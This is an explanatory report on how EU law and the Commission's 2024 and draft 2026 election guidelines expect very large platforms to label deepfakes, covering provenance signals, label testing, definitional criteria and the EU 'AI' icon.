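# Deepfake labels in EU elections: what the Commission's guidelines ask of platforms, and how labels are tested

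## Background: the laws, the labels and what "effective" can mean

A deepfake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio clip or video that resembles real people, places or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. An example is a fabricated recording in which a candidate seems to admit to buying votes. An AI label is a notice on a post that AI generated or altered the content, usually a few words near the account name or caption. A veracity label concerns whether a claim is true, regardless of how the content was made. A party can use AI to illustrate an accurate statistic, and many false claims are made without AI.

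Two EU laws affect who should label what. The Digital Services Act (2022) governs the services on which content spreads, and the AI Act (2024) governs the companies that build AI systems and the people and organisations that use them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, a legal analysis and audit of four platforms, describe this as a split between generating content and disseminating it.

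### The Digital Services Act: a duty to reduce risk, with labels as one option

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large platforms. These are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, that the European Commission (the EU's executive arm) has formally designated. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land, a trade news site, dates the first designations to 25 April 2023, when the Commission named 17 platforms and two search engines. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, puts the total at 28 by the end of August 2026.

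The European Commission lists 416.6 million monthly EU users for YouTube, 259 million each for Facebook and Instagram, 135.9 million for TikTok and 115.1 million for X, based on the companies' own reports. Designation can also apply to one part of a service. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), WhatsApp crossed the threshold through Channels, its feature for broadcasting to a wide audience. Its private messaging does not count as an online platform, so the duties described here do not cover deepfakes shared in private chats.

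Those duties come in two stages. Under Article 34, in the text that the Council of the EU published, each very large platform must first assess the systemic risks that arise from its design and use. It must do this at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The platform must consider how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affect each risk, whether people are deliberately manipulating the service, and whether the risks differ between countries and languages.

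Article 35 then obliges the platform to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It lists eleven examples, and the last, Article 35(1)(k), concerns deepfakes. Platforms can make deepfakes distinguishable "through prominent markings", and they can give users an easy way to disclose them. A disclosure tool is a control that lets users do this, typically a switch in the upload screen that marks a post as AI-generated.

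The law introduces its eleven examples with "may include", so a platform does not break it merely by lacking AI labels, but it must defend whatever it does instead. Under Article 37, it must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. Article 35(3) empowers the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks, and the Commission used that power to issue its election guidance, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). Rijsbosch and colleagues read the law and the guidance together as a clear expectation that platforms will label, but not a direct obligation. They also point out that much remains open, including what a label should look like and how a platform should handle the risk of labelling the wrong post.

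Point (k) does not mention AI, so it covers any generated or manipulated item that meets its description, including a deceptive edit made by hand in Photoshop. The AI Act is narrower here because it covers only content generated or manipulated with AI.

### The AI Act: marks from providers, disclosure from deployers

Article 50 of the AI Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. A provider, such as the company behind an image generator, develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a campaign agency does when it generates a video for an advertisement.

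Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 50* (consolidated text) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the content as artificial. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

Under Article 50(4), anyone who deploys AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Paragraph 5 requires the disclosure to be clear and to appear no later than the viewer's first exposure. Evidently satirical or artistic work needs only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency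 obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A grace period ran until 2 December 2026, but only for the marking duty on systems already on the market before 2 August. Legislators created the grace period in July 2026 by adding Article 111(4) through an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Deployers had no grace period. Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August, though the Commission encourages deployers to do so. Article 50 therefore did not require anyone to mark or disclose deepfakes in any European election before August 2026. AI labels in those elections were based on the Digital Services Act and the platforms' own rules.

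### Why personal use leaves the work to platforms

The AI Act does not treat a platform as a deployer when it merely carries content made by others. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) "strongly" encourage such platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but impose no duty under the AI Act to do either.

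The Act also exempts people who use AI for "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission's examples include a person who generates deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Use becomes professional when the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or acts for a business or other professional deployer.

Under Article 50, whether someone must disclose a fake video of a party leader depends on who made it. An advertising agency that made it for a rival party is a deployer and must disclose. The rival party may not be a deployer if it only commissioned the work and took no decisions about the use of AI. An influencer who earns a regular income from such videos is also a deployer. A supporter who made the same video at home has no duty to disclose, even though viewers see an identical clip and the supporter's version may well spread furthest.

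The exemption applies only to the user, so the AI tool's provider must still mark the supporter's video in a machine-readable form. That mark should still be there when the video reaches the platform, but viewers can't see it, and the video has no visible label. The platform is then the only party left that can turn the mark into a label viewers can see. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that labelling by platforms probably remains essential, and the structure of the law supports that conclusion.

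Some content will not carry even the hidden mark. Article 50 formally covers deployers outside the EU who direct their deepfakes at a European audience. But in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) argues that the Act has almost no practical effect on a hostile actor who runs a modified open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on private machines.

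### Provenance signals and the two routes to a label

A provenance signal is machine-readable information about a file's origin. *AI made it?*, a guide by the advisory firm Ecovis, lists four kinds, which work quite differently.

Metadata, the simplest method, consists of text fields stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. One field can name the AI tool used, but anyone can edit or delete the metadata.

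A signed content credential is cryptographically signed metadata, and the best-known standard for it is C2PA. The AI tool computes a short digest of the file, attaches a statement of how the file was made, and signs both with a private key. A platform that holds the matching public key can then confirm that nobody has changed the file or the statement since. The signature cannot prevent someone from removing the whole credential, which leaves a file that looks like any other.

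An invisible watermark consists of changes to pixels or sound that are too slight for a person to perceive. Because it is part of the content itself, it can survive copying that destroys metadata, though heavy editing may weaken it. A platform needs the right detector to read it.

Fingerprinting leaves the file untouched. The provider stores a compact summary of each output, against which others can later compare a suspicious file.

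Each of these can fail between the AI tool and the viewer. Kovalchuk notes that a screenshot, a change of format or a re-save can cause this, and metadata is the most fragile. According to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has identified no single technique that meets the Act's standard, so providers need to combine several.

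An intact signal is good evidence that an AI tool was used on the file, but it doesn't show whether the result resembles a real person or would fool anyone. A holiday photograph with a small AI retouch may contain the same metadata as a forged speech. A missing signal is only weak evidence that no AI tool was used.

AI labels on posts are either creator-applied or platform-applied. The person posting adds a creator-applied label through the disclosure tool. This requires no detection technology and works even when all provenance signals have been lost, but it depends on the poster's knowledge and honesty, and people who set out to deceive have the least reason to use it. The platform usually applies its own label after its software detects a provenance signal, and sometimes after a classifier has estimated from the content alone that AI produced it. Platform-applied labels don't need the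 poster's cooperation, but provenance detection works only if the signal survives until the content is posted and the platform checks for it.

### Five steps from label to effect

Both laws use the word "effective", but they apply it to different things. Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies it to marking techniques, which work if software can find the mark. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act applies it to measures against risks, such as the risk to an election. The European Commission's stated reason for telling people about AI content is an intermediate goal, to help them make informed decisions. A label can do that without making the election safer, because a viewer may learn that a video is synthetic and still believe its message.

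It helps to break the path from label to outcome into five steps, since researchers test them with different methods.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | The post carries an AI label | Upload tests and audits of live posts |
| Noticed | The viewer looks at the label or remembers it | Eye-tracking and recall studies |
| Understood | The viewer grasps what the label means | Surveys and interviews about label wording |
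| Changes belief | The viewer trusts the content, or its claim, less | Randomised experiments with labelled and unlabelled versions |
| Changes behaviour | The viewer shares, comments or votes differently | Experiments on sharing; platforms' tests on live users |

The measure for the first step is coverage, the share of posts needing a label that have one. The two methods differ in how researchers decide which posts need a label. In an upload test, researchers generate the files themselves, so they know which ones need a label, but the posts are artificial. Auditors of live posts study what users see, but have to judge by eye which posts are AI-generated. Comparisons of platform rules test none of the five steps, but they show what each platform has promised to label.

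The measure for the second step is the noticing rate, the share of people shown a label who look at it or remember it. Because looking and remembering differ, two studies can report very different rates without contradicting each other. Wording matters at the third step because viewers may mistake a process label, which describes how someone made the content, for a harm label, which warns that the content may mislead.

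Case reports from election campaigns can show whether a particular deepfake was labelled when it mattered, but they seldom show what effect the label had, because nobody observed the same campaign without it. Platforms hold the logs, so they could in principle track whether users who saw a deepfake went on to share it.

The rates at each step multiply, so a strong result at one step can mean little overall. In an invented example, half of the deepfakes that people view carry a label, 40 per cent of viewers notice a label when there is one, and three quarters of those understand it. A label is then noticed and understood in 15 of every 100 viewings (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15). If belief falls by 20 percentage points in those 15 and nowhere else, the average fall over all viewings is 3 points. An experiment that showed the labelled post alone on a screen, with a large, plainly worded label, might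 find a fall close to 20 points, which would be accurate for people who notice and understand the label but not for all viewings.

Labels can also increase belief in unlabelled deepfakes through implied authenticity, the tendency to trust unlabelled content more because other content carries labels. If this raised belief by 2 points across the unlabelled half, the average fall in belief would shrink from 3 points to 2.

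This arithmetic simplifies real cases. The people who notice labels may be those who were already suspicious, and the deepfakes that escape labelling may be the most convincing. Labels can also change behaviour without changing belief. Someone who fully believes what a video shows may still hesitate to share it if it has an AI label.

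## What the Commission's election guidelines ask for

The Commission consulted the public on its election guidelines from 8 February to 7 March 2024, received 77 replies, and published the final text on 26 April, six weeks before voting began in the European Parliament elections. The advice on labelling deepfakes is in a single item, paragraph 40(b), of fewer than 200 words. Most of the 78 paragraphs cover other subjects, such as information on how to vote, fact-checking, recommender systems and contact with national authorities.

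The European Commission wants platforms to apply the guidelines in every national election and every election to the European Parliament. For regional and local elections and referendums, platforms decide based on their own risk assessments. Measures should start at least one to six months before the electoral period and continue for at least a month after the vote. Platforms may also keep them in place all year, which is probably more practical for labels because a labelling option on the upload screen is awkward to turn on and off country by country.

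### Paragraph 40(b), point by point

The Commission's core request is that platforms "clearly label, or otherwise make distinguishable through prominent markings" any deepfake. To count as a deepfake, an image, recording or video must "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". It must also either appreciably resemble an existing person, object, place or event, or show as real something that never happened. A fabricated scene of officials burning ballots therefore counts even if nobody in it exists. Obvious caricatures and all written text fall outside the definition.

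The Commission does not specify whose judgement determines whether something appears authentic, so it is unclear whether a clumsy fake of a prime minister that fools only a tenth of viewers would count. The definition covers "synthetic or manipulated" media, including edits made by hand, but the advice on tools and label design mentions only AI-generated content. A platform that relies on provenance signals from AI tools will miss hand-edited fakes, and it could cite the narrower wording in its defence.

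The Commission recommends that platforms give users "standard and easy to use interfaces and tools" for adding labels to AI-generated content. It does not explain "standard", which could mean that the tools should be a regular part of the upload screen or that they should look alike across platforms. It also does not recommend that platforms require ordinary users to use them. A supporter who makes a fake video of a party leader at home has no duty to disclose it under the AI Act, and has none under the guidelines either, unless the platform's own rules impose one.

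The Commission asks for labels that users recognise easily, and asks platforms to consider their graphics, position and timing. Graphics covers the icon, the colour and the size of the lettering. Position covers whether the label is a banner across the picture, a line of small type under the account name, or a notice that appears only when someone opens a menu. Timing matters most for video, where a label might appear before the first frame, stay on screen throughout, or fade after two seconds. The Commission tells platforms to draw on scientific research and does not recommend any particular choice.

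The Commission cites one example of that research in footnote 31, a 2023 paper by Tom Dobber, Sanne Kruikemeier and colleagues. *The effect of traffic light veracity labels* tested labels that rate the truth of political advertisements. Findings about such labels don't automatically apply to AI labels, and designers get no direct answer from the paper about how large an AI label should be or where it should go. The footnote does begin "See for example", and elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission treats fact-checking labels as a separate measure.

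Platforms should then test their labels before release and "adapt and improve them based on feedback and experience". The Commission does not define what a label must achieve to pass. Its phrase "easily recognised by users" points to noticing and understanding, the second and third of the five steps between a label and its effect. The paper in the footnote is about credibility, which is part of the fourth step. A platform that tested only whether people could spot the label could fairly claim to have followed the advice, even if everyone who spotted it still believed the video.

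Finally, a labelled post should keep its label when other users share it on the same platform. This is easy with a share button, because the shared post points to the original and the platform can show the same label. It is much harder when someone downloads the video and uploads it again, whether to the same platform or another service, because the new file may lack the original's metadata and the platform has to recognise the video again. The Commission's wording covers sharing "on the platform", so it does not cover copies on other services, and it is unclear whether a fresh upload counts as sharing.

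### Detection, advertising and political speech

Platforms have to find AI content before they can label it, and the Commission addresses detection in two paragraphs of the guidelines. Under paragraph 39(a), services that people can use to create deceptive AI content, such as a social network with its own image generator, should make their output detectable with watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs or fingerprints. This applies especially to content about candidates, politicians or parties. Under paragraph 40(d), services that people can use to spread such content should adapt their moderation and algorithms to detect the same signals, and should work with AI companies to make detection reliable.

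The European Commission recommends hidden marks more strongly than labels that voters would see. In paragraph 39, which covers hidden marks, it recommends that services "have the following risk mitigation measures in place". In paragraph 40, which contains the advice on labels, it recommends only that they "consider" the measures. Both paragraphs limit their recommendations to measures that are technically feasible. The difference is perhaps because a company controls the output of its own generator but has far less control over what other people upload. A platform that considered labels and decided against them would not obviously have departed from the text.

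The guidelines are firmer on advertising. Under paragraph 40(c), platforms should give advertisers a way to label AI-generated content and require them to use it whenever an advertisement contains such content. This covers more than deepfakes. For example, a campaign that used AI to draw a sunset behind its candidate would need the label. The Commission also wants political advertisements to carry a separate label with details of the sponsor, and fact-checkers' verdicts to appear on content they have identified as disinformation. A single paid video could therefore need an AI label, a sponsorship label and a fact-checking label. The guidelines don't explain how to fit all of these on a phone screen, or which to leave out if they don't fit.

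Labels are only one of the tools in the guidelines. Paragraph 40(a) asks platforms to reduce the reach of AI content that spreads falsehoods about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities at polling stations, and to tell the public whether they enforce their rules by "labelling, marking, demoting or removing". Combining these measures makes sense for protecting an election, but it makes the effect of the label harder to judge later. If a platform labels a deepfake and demotes it on the same afternoon, either step could explain a fall in sharing.

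Under paragraph 41, platforms that act against lawful AI content that could harm voters' choices should consider the effect on freedom of expression, "including political expression, parody and satire". The Commission also asks them to assess the impact on fundamental rights, in particular before they decide what kinds of deceptive AI content to remove. It gives less guidance on labelling satire. A sketch with a deepfake of a chancellor may be obvious satire to people who know the comedian but confuse those who see the clip without context. The AI Act has a lighter form of disclosure for evident satire, described earlier, but paragraph 40(b) has no equivalent, so platforms have to decide whether such a clip "falsely appears" authentic.

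### Tests, targets and post-election reviews

In paragraph 28, the European Commission gives its fullest advice on testing, which applies to every election measure, including labels. It recommends that platforms design "conceptually valid performance metrics", for example through A/B testing. In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to two versions of a feature and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups can be attributed to the feature.

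To test an AI label, a platform might put the notice under the account name for half the users and across the bottom of the video for the other half. An hour later, it could ask a sample from each group whether the video had carried a label. If 30 per cent noticed one version and 35 per cent the other, detecting that difference at the error rates statisticians usually accept would take about 1,400 answers per version, which a very large platform could easily collect.

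The Commission wants the metrics to be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). "By four weeks before polling day, half of the users shown a label in a test will remember it an hour later" meets that standard if the platform has grounds to think half is achievable, but "We will make our labels more visible" is too vague. The Commission also wants both numbers and qualitative evidence. It asks platforms to set these measures for a particular election, which makes sense because a label that works in German may be unclear in Maltese.

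Under paragraph 28, platforms should also test the "potentially unintended impact" of a measure, as well as the intended one. For AI labels, the obvious candidate is implied authenticity, where labels on some posts make people trust unlabelled posts more. Testing only the labelled posts would not detect this effect. The platform would also have to compare how people judge unlabelled posts in a feed with some labels and in a feed with none. This requires a larger experiment, which the Commission does not spell out.

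After the vote, paragraphs 59 to 62 call for a review. Each platform should assess whether its measures worked, whether it met its own targets, and what it should change, taking account of contributions from independent researchers, civil society groups and fact-checkers. The Commission lists the figures it wants included:

- the average and the spread of response times, both for breaches of the platform's terms and for content that users or outside groups reported;
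- the average and the spread of reach and engagement for content on which the platform took action;
- the number of breaches of certain election policies, and instances of information manipulation;
- the reach of measures such as media literacy campaigns and official voting information.

Asking for the spread as well as the average is sensible, because an average response time of six hours could include one video that stayed up for three days and reached more people than all the others combined. Labels are covered by this list only if a platform chooses to count labelled posts among the content it acted on. The Commission does not request the number of posts labelled, the share of known deepfakes that got a label in time, or the noticing rate. A platform would have to report those only if it had already set them as its own targets.

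The review starts out as an internal document. The Commission may require a confidential copy, and it recommends that platforms publish a public version, but the 2024 text sets no deadline for publication. A later section covers whether the platforms published such reviews or any tests of their labels.

### Advice on how to meet a binding duty

The Commission issued the guidelines as non-binding advice under Article 35(3) of the Digital Services Act. Platforms' legal duty comes from Article 35(1), which requires them to mitigate the risks they have identified. A platform with inadequate defences against election deepfakes breaches that duty, whether or not its staff have read the guidelines.

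When the Commission published the guidelines, however, it described a stronger practical effect. Platforms that do not follow them "must prove to the Commission that the measures undertaken are equally effective", according to its press release, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law. If the Commission receives information that casts doubt on those measures, it can demand more details or open formal proceedings. Regulators often call this approach "comply or explain".

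The demand for equal effectiveness appears in the press release but not in the guidelines. A press release cannot create a legal duty, so a platform could reasonably dispute in court that it has to prove equal effectiveness. But the demand is worth taking seriously as a forecast of how Commission officials will behave.

To show that an alternative works as well as the recommended label, a platform needs to know how well the label works, and the Commission has set no figure for this. For example, a platform that halves the reach of every suspected deepfake instead of labelling it can measure the fall in views, but has no benchmark to compare that fall with.

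The European Commission also does not promise that a platform which follows all the advice has met its duty. It offers voluntary reviews of a platform's measures before and after particular elections, but cautions that its feedback would not be a full assessment of compliance and would not limit its powers to investigate. It also reserves the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as it gains experience. Platforms therefore have a reason to follow the advice, because departing from it invites questions, but much less reason to do more than the minimum, because the text does not distinguish a good label from a token one.

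### What the guidelines leave open

The Commission does not suggest wording for labels. A platform may write "AI-generated", which is a process label, or "This video may mislead you", which is a harm label, and viewers may well interpret the two differently. The Commission also sets no minimum size, contrast or time on screen. It sets no deadline for labelling a deepfake after it appears, although a fake recording released on the eve of a vote can do damage within a day. It has no targets for the share of deepfakes that platforms label or the share of viewers who notice the labels.

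The lack of guidance on error is perhaps the most awkward gap, because every platform must balance missing deepfakes against wrongly labelling genuine videos. Suppose a platform's users post 10 million videos a day, of which 10,000 are deepfakes. If its detector catches 90 per cent of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine videos, it labels 9,000 deepfakes and almost 100,000 genuine videos, so more than nine labels in ten are wrong. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only one genuine video in 10,000 but catch just 60 per cent of the deepfakes. About six labels in seven would then be right, but 4,000 deepfakes a day would go unlabelled. The first setting would mark some candidates' real speeches as fake, while the second would leave more forgeries of candidates unmarked. The Commission's request for "reliable and effective" detection does not settle which setting a platform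 should use.

Before the guidelines were final, a February article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, objected that the draft failed to make proportionality concrete. It suggested a tiered programme built on a limited set of permanent measures. It also asked the Commission to state whether the guidelines covered lawful content, and warned that if they did, the Commission was moving into legally unexplored territory. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, complained in its response to the draft that platforms had no guidelines for assessing "systemic risk". It also pointed to delays in the powers that would give outsiders access to data.

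The final text covers lawful content, since paragraph 41 refers expressly to "legal but harmful" AI content. The text is less specific about proportionality. In paragraph 14, the European Commission states that the right measures depend on the specific service and its risks. The guidelines apply to search engines as well as social networks, and a rule written for a full-screen video feed would make little sense on a page of search results. Detailed rules also become outdated as the fakes and the apps change.

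That reply is convincing for wording, size and position, but weaker for measurement. The share of users who notice a label can be compared between Facebook and TikTok if both companies ask the same question after the same interval. The 2024 text lets the platforms choose the label, the test and the pass mark. The Commission could have left design to the platforms but specified a common test, which would have let outsiders see which labels worked. Alternatively, it could have asked each platform to publish its own target and score.

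### From the 2025 toolkit to the pressure for a revision

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the Digital Services Act. The coordinators sit together on the European Board for Digital Services, which issued the *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* with the European Commission in 2025. The toolkit builds on the 2024 guidelines and guides the coordinators in protecting elections, with particular attention to freedom of expression and the rights to vote and to stand as a candidate.

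Such guidance helps only where a coordinator has the authority to use it. Spain held a general election on 29 November 2026, and its coordinator lacked the powers to press platforms to act, according to *Disinfo Update* (2026), the newsletter of EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that monitors disinformation.

The European Democracy Shield, a broad programme against information manipulation that the Commission presented on 12 November 2025, also covered elections. Two days earlier, *Online services to get crisis protocol, AI poll guidance* (Brandstätter, Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2025) described a draft with two measures that bear on deepfakes: a crisis protocol for online services and guidance on the use of AI in electoral processes. In the version that the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission warns that developments in AI can "severely impact the democratic space, including electoral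 processes". The crisis protocol would be most useful in an emergency, such as a forged recording that spreads the night before a vote. The guidance could also affect what parties do over a whole campaign, including whether they label their own synthetic videos.

In March 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to ask for an urgent update of the guidelines, as Tar and Bertuzzi reported in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* (2026). His two main demands, neither of which concerned labels, were stricter controls on the algorithms platforms use to promote content and a stronger role for member states in supervising platforms. The European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, also called for a swift revision.

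### The draft of November 2026

The Commission held a two-week consultation on a revised draft from 10 to 23 November 2026, about half as long as the one in 2024. It said in its press release, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, that the update is based on two years of experience with the law and with the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

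The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* sets out five main changes. Platforms should detect and dismantle networks of fake accounts earlier. They should test their recommender systems for manipulation before every national election, and keep a record of changes to those systems in the six months before a vote. They should label deepfakes clearly, keep the labels on when users share the posts, and quickly take down illegal deepfakes of candidates. They should give candidates dedicated channels for reporting threats and impersonation. They should also report on their work within 30 days of an election.

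| Subject | The 2024 guidelines | The Commission's summary of the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on deepfakes | Platforms should consider clear labels, where technically feasible | Platforms should label deepfakes clearly |
| Reshared posts | Labels should stay on when users share within the platform | Labels should stay on when users share |
| Disclosure tools | Platforms should offer standard, easy-to-use tools | Not among the main changes |
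| Tests of labels | Platforms should test before release and improve afterwards | Not among the main changes |
| Illegal deepfakes of candidates | No separate recommendation | Platforms should take them down fast |
| Post-election reports | Internal review and a public version, with no deadline | Report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days, and a public version |

Both points on labels that the Commission presents as "new safeguards" were already in paragraph 40(b). They may now be stronger, because the summary leaves out the word "consider" and any reference to technical feasibility, though a one-line summary would probably drop such qualifications anyway. The summary also does not mention disclosure tools or tests of labels. This is not evidence that the Commission has abandoned either recommendation, since a list of main changes leaves out whatever stays the same.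 The omission does suggest that a common measure of whether people notice labels was not one of the Commission's main aims.

The draft makes a more substantial change to reporting. Under the 2024 text, a platform writes an internal review, which the Commission may ask to see. Under the draft, the platform would send a report to the Commission and the national authorities within a month, early enough for regulators to use it before the next election elsewhere in the EU. How much regulators could learn about labels from these reports would depend on which figures platforms have to include.

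Agerpres' *Comisia Europeană a deschis consultări privind noi orientări împotriva deepfake-urilor* (2026), a report by the Romanian news agency based on Spanish agency copy, gives more detail. Platforms would strengthen their measures in the last month before a vote. They would check new registrations, limit the number of accounts per person and show the country each account is run from. Chatbots and AI search engines would cite reliable and official sources, warn about possible errors and avoid sources under EU sanctions. The account checks could deter organised networks from spreading deepfakes in a way that labels cannot, because these networks have no reason to label their forgeries but would risk losing their accounts.

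The new guidelines would have the same legal force as the current ones. Agerpres describes them as non-binding, though platforms that depart from them are still expected to show that their own measures are equally effective. The European Commission also stresses that the guidelines are "content-neutral" and do not ask platforms to delete lawful content. This partly addresses the old worry about free speech, since the new demand for fast removal applies only to deepfakes that are already illegal. A lawful but deceptive deepfake would stay up, and viewers would depend on the label to recognise it as fake.

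The Commission has not yet published the final version of the guidelines. EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for it on 2 December 2026, so Spain voted under the 2024 text. The draft keeps the old timetable, under which platforms should have their measures running one to six months before a vote. France and Poland hold elections in 2027, and the six-month mark for the French presidential election in the spring has already passed.

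## Comparing platform rules and disclosure tools with the guidelines

To follow the 2024 election guidelines, a platform must first decide which posts need a label, but the guidelines define a deepfake only briefly. The European Commission explained the term in much more detail in its July 2026 guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act, which split the definition into four criteria and give examples of content that does and does not count as a deepfake.

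Those guidelines interpret the AI Act, so they don't formally settle what platforms should label under the Digital Services Act. Although the two laws cover different tools and parties, their definitions are nearly identical and set the same standard for how realistic or deceptive a post has to be. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore used the July criteria as their benchmark for platforms, which seems reasonable while the Commission has published nothing more specific.

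### Three election posts and four criteria

A post counts as a deepfake only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower fails here.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which means an animal or other living thing.
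4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how someone made it, while truthfulness concerns whether its facts are right.

The second criterion ended a dispute among legal scholars, some of whom feared that the word "existing" would limit the law to identifiable people and real events. The Commission interprets the law as also covering invented people and events that are plausible, as the election guidelines already did.

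Three invented posts about the same candidate serve as examples here. The first is a photorealistic AI video of a speech she never gave. The second is an AI-generated cartoon of her with her hand in a till. The third is real footage of her leaving a meeting, altered with AI to put an envelope of cash in her hand.

| Criterion | Fake speech | Cartoon | Real video with added envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
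| Close resemblance | Yes | Arguable, since a caricature keeps distinctive features | Yes |
| Exists or plausibly could | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person, object, place, entity or event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falsely appears authentic or truthful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deepfake? | Yes | No | Yes |

The fake speech is the easy case, because the Commission's own examples include an AI video in which someone resembling a politician addresses an audience. The maker's intentions are irrelevant. It probably doesn't matter either whether the candidate approved the video and agrees with what it says, since a speech that never took place is not authentic even when its content is accurate. The Commission also lists a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, which a company would presumably make with the executive's approval. On that logic, a party that generates a video of its own leader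 must label it, just as a rival who forges one must.

The cartoon fails the fourth criterion because viewers don't mistake a drawing for a recording. It could still be unfair or defamatory. Rijsbosch and colleagues found plenty of potentially harmful content outside the criteria, including clearly stylised pictures of politicians. The answer might change if the cartoon had a soundtrack in the candidate's cloned voice, since audio can be a deepfake on its own and listeners might believe she had said the words.

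The Commission treats photorealistic satire differently from cartoons. In its example, an AI-altered image places a real politician in a scene mocking his policies. The image is a deepfake, but the lighter form of disclosure is enough as long as the satire is evident. The ordinary labelling duty applies if the audience might be unsure whether the image is satire, or if the post also aims to inform.

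Added objects are the hardest case. The Commission excludes minor edits, such as removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting or reducing background noise, and whether an edit is excluded depends on how it affects what viewers believe. Adding an envelope of cash changes the meaning of the whole scene, while adding a potted plant to hide a cable probably changes nothing that matters. A provenance signal alone would not distinguish between these two edits. Rijsbosch and colleagues treat inserted objects as manipulation, not standard editing, but the result must still meet the four criteria to count as a deepfake.

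The July guidelines also help clarify whose judgement decides whether something appears authentic, which the 2024 text left open. Under the Commission's test, people who make deepfakes must consider not the average viewer but everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children, older people and those who know little about AI. It may be enough that the content would fool one of these groups. A clumsy fake of a prime minister that deceives only a tenth of viewers can therefore count as a deepfake, and if it was posted on a public account, its maker could hardly claim that those viewers were unforeseeable.

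Even so, the criteria leave much room for disagreement. Pairs of annotators on Rijsbosch and colleagues' team applied them to about 450 real posts and, before any discussion, agreed on whether a post was a deepfake in 84 per cent of cases. The annotators were researchers with a detailed codebook and time to think. Moderators working quickly would probably agree less often, as would ordinary users deciding whether to label their own posts.

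### The Code of Practice and the EU icon

A separate document, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, covers what the disclosure should look like. Published on 10 June 2026, it is a set of voluntary commitments that providers and deployers can sign to help show that they comply with Article 50. Six independent experts led the drafting over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same name.

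Deployers who sign the Code agree to label deepfakes with a common EU icon or an equivalent of their own. The main element of either must be the capital letters "AI", unless national language laws require a translation. Size, colour and typeface can vary as long as people can read and recognise the icon.

PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* describes three versions of the icon. One is a basic version, one marks fully AI-generated content, and one marks human-made content that someone has partially modified with AI. The fake speech would get the "fully generated" icon and the envelope video the "partially modified" one. Anyone can download the icons for free in black, white or semi-transparent.

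Placement depends on the medium. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, an article on a technology news site, summarises the rules as follows:

| Medium | Where the disclosure goes |
|---|---|
| Image | In an unobstructed position, with the top-right corner as the suggestion |
| Video | In the same position, at the start and again after any advertising break |
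| Audio only | A spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders in live or long recordings |
| Text | Above or near the headline |

Under the Code, viewers must be able to recognise a visual label at once, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention, and the label must stay on screen long enough for them to notice it. It should be part of the image or video itself, though an overlay drawn by an app is acceptable if it appears to sit on the content. Artistic and satirical works are subject to separate, lighter rules. The Code is much more specific about position and timing than the election guidelines, which only tell platforms to consult the research.

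These commitments bind only signatories, and only when they deploy AI themselves. A platform that carries other people's posts is not a deployer, so the drafters could only encourage signatory platforms to offer the EU icon or an equivalent, for example in their upload screens. The Code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

The July guidelines give campaigns a reason to want such tools. According to the European Commission, a deployer can meet its legal duty on a very large platform by using the platform's labelling tool, if the tool's disclosure is clear and distinguishable. A notice that is easy to overlook or buried under several layers of menus does not meet that standard. An advertising agency that relies on a poor tool therefore remains responsible for the failure, even though it had no say in the tool's design.

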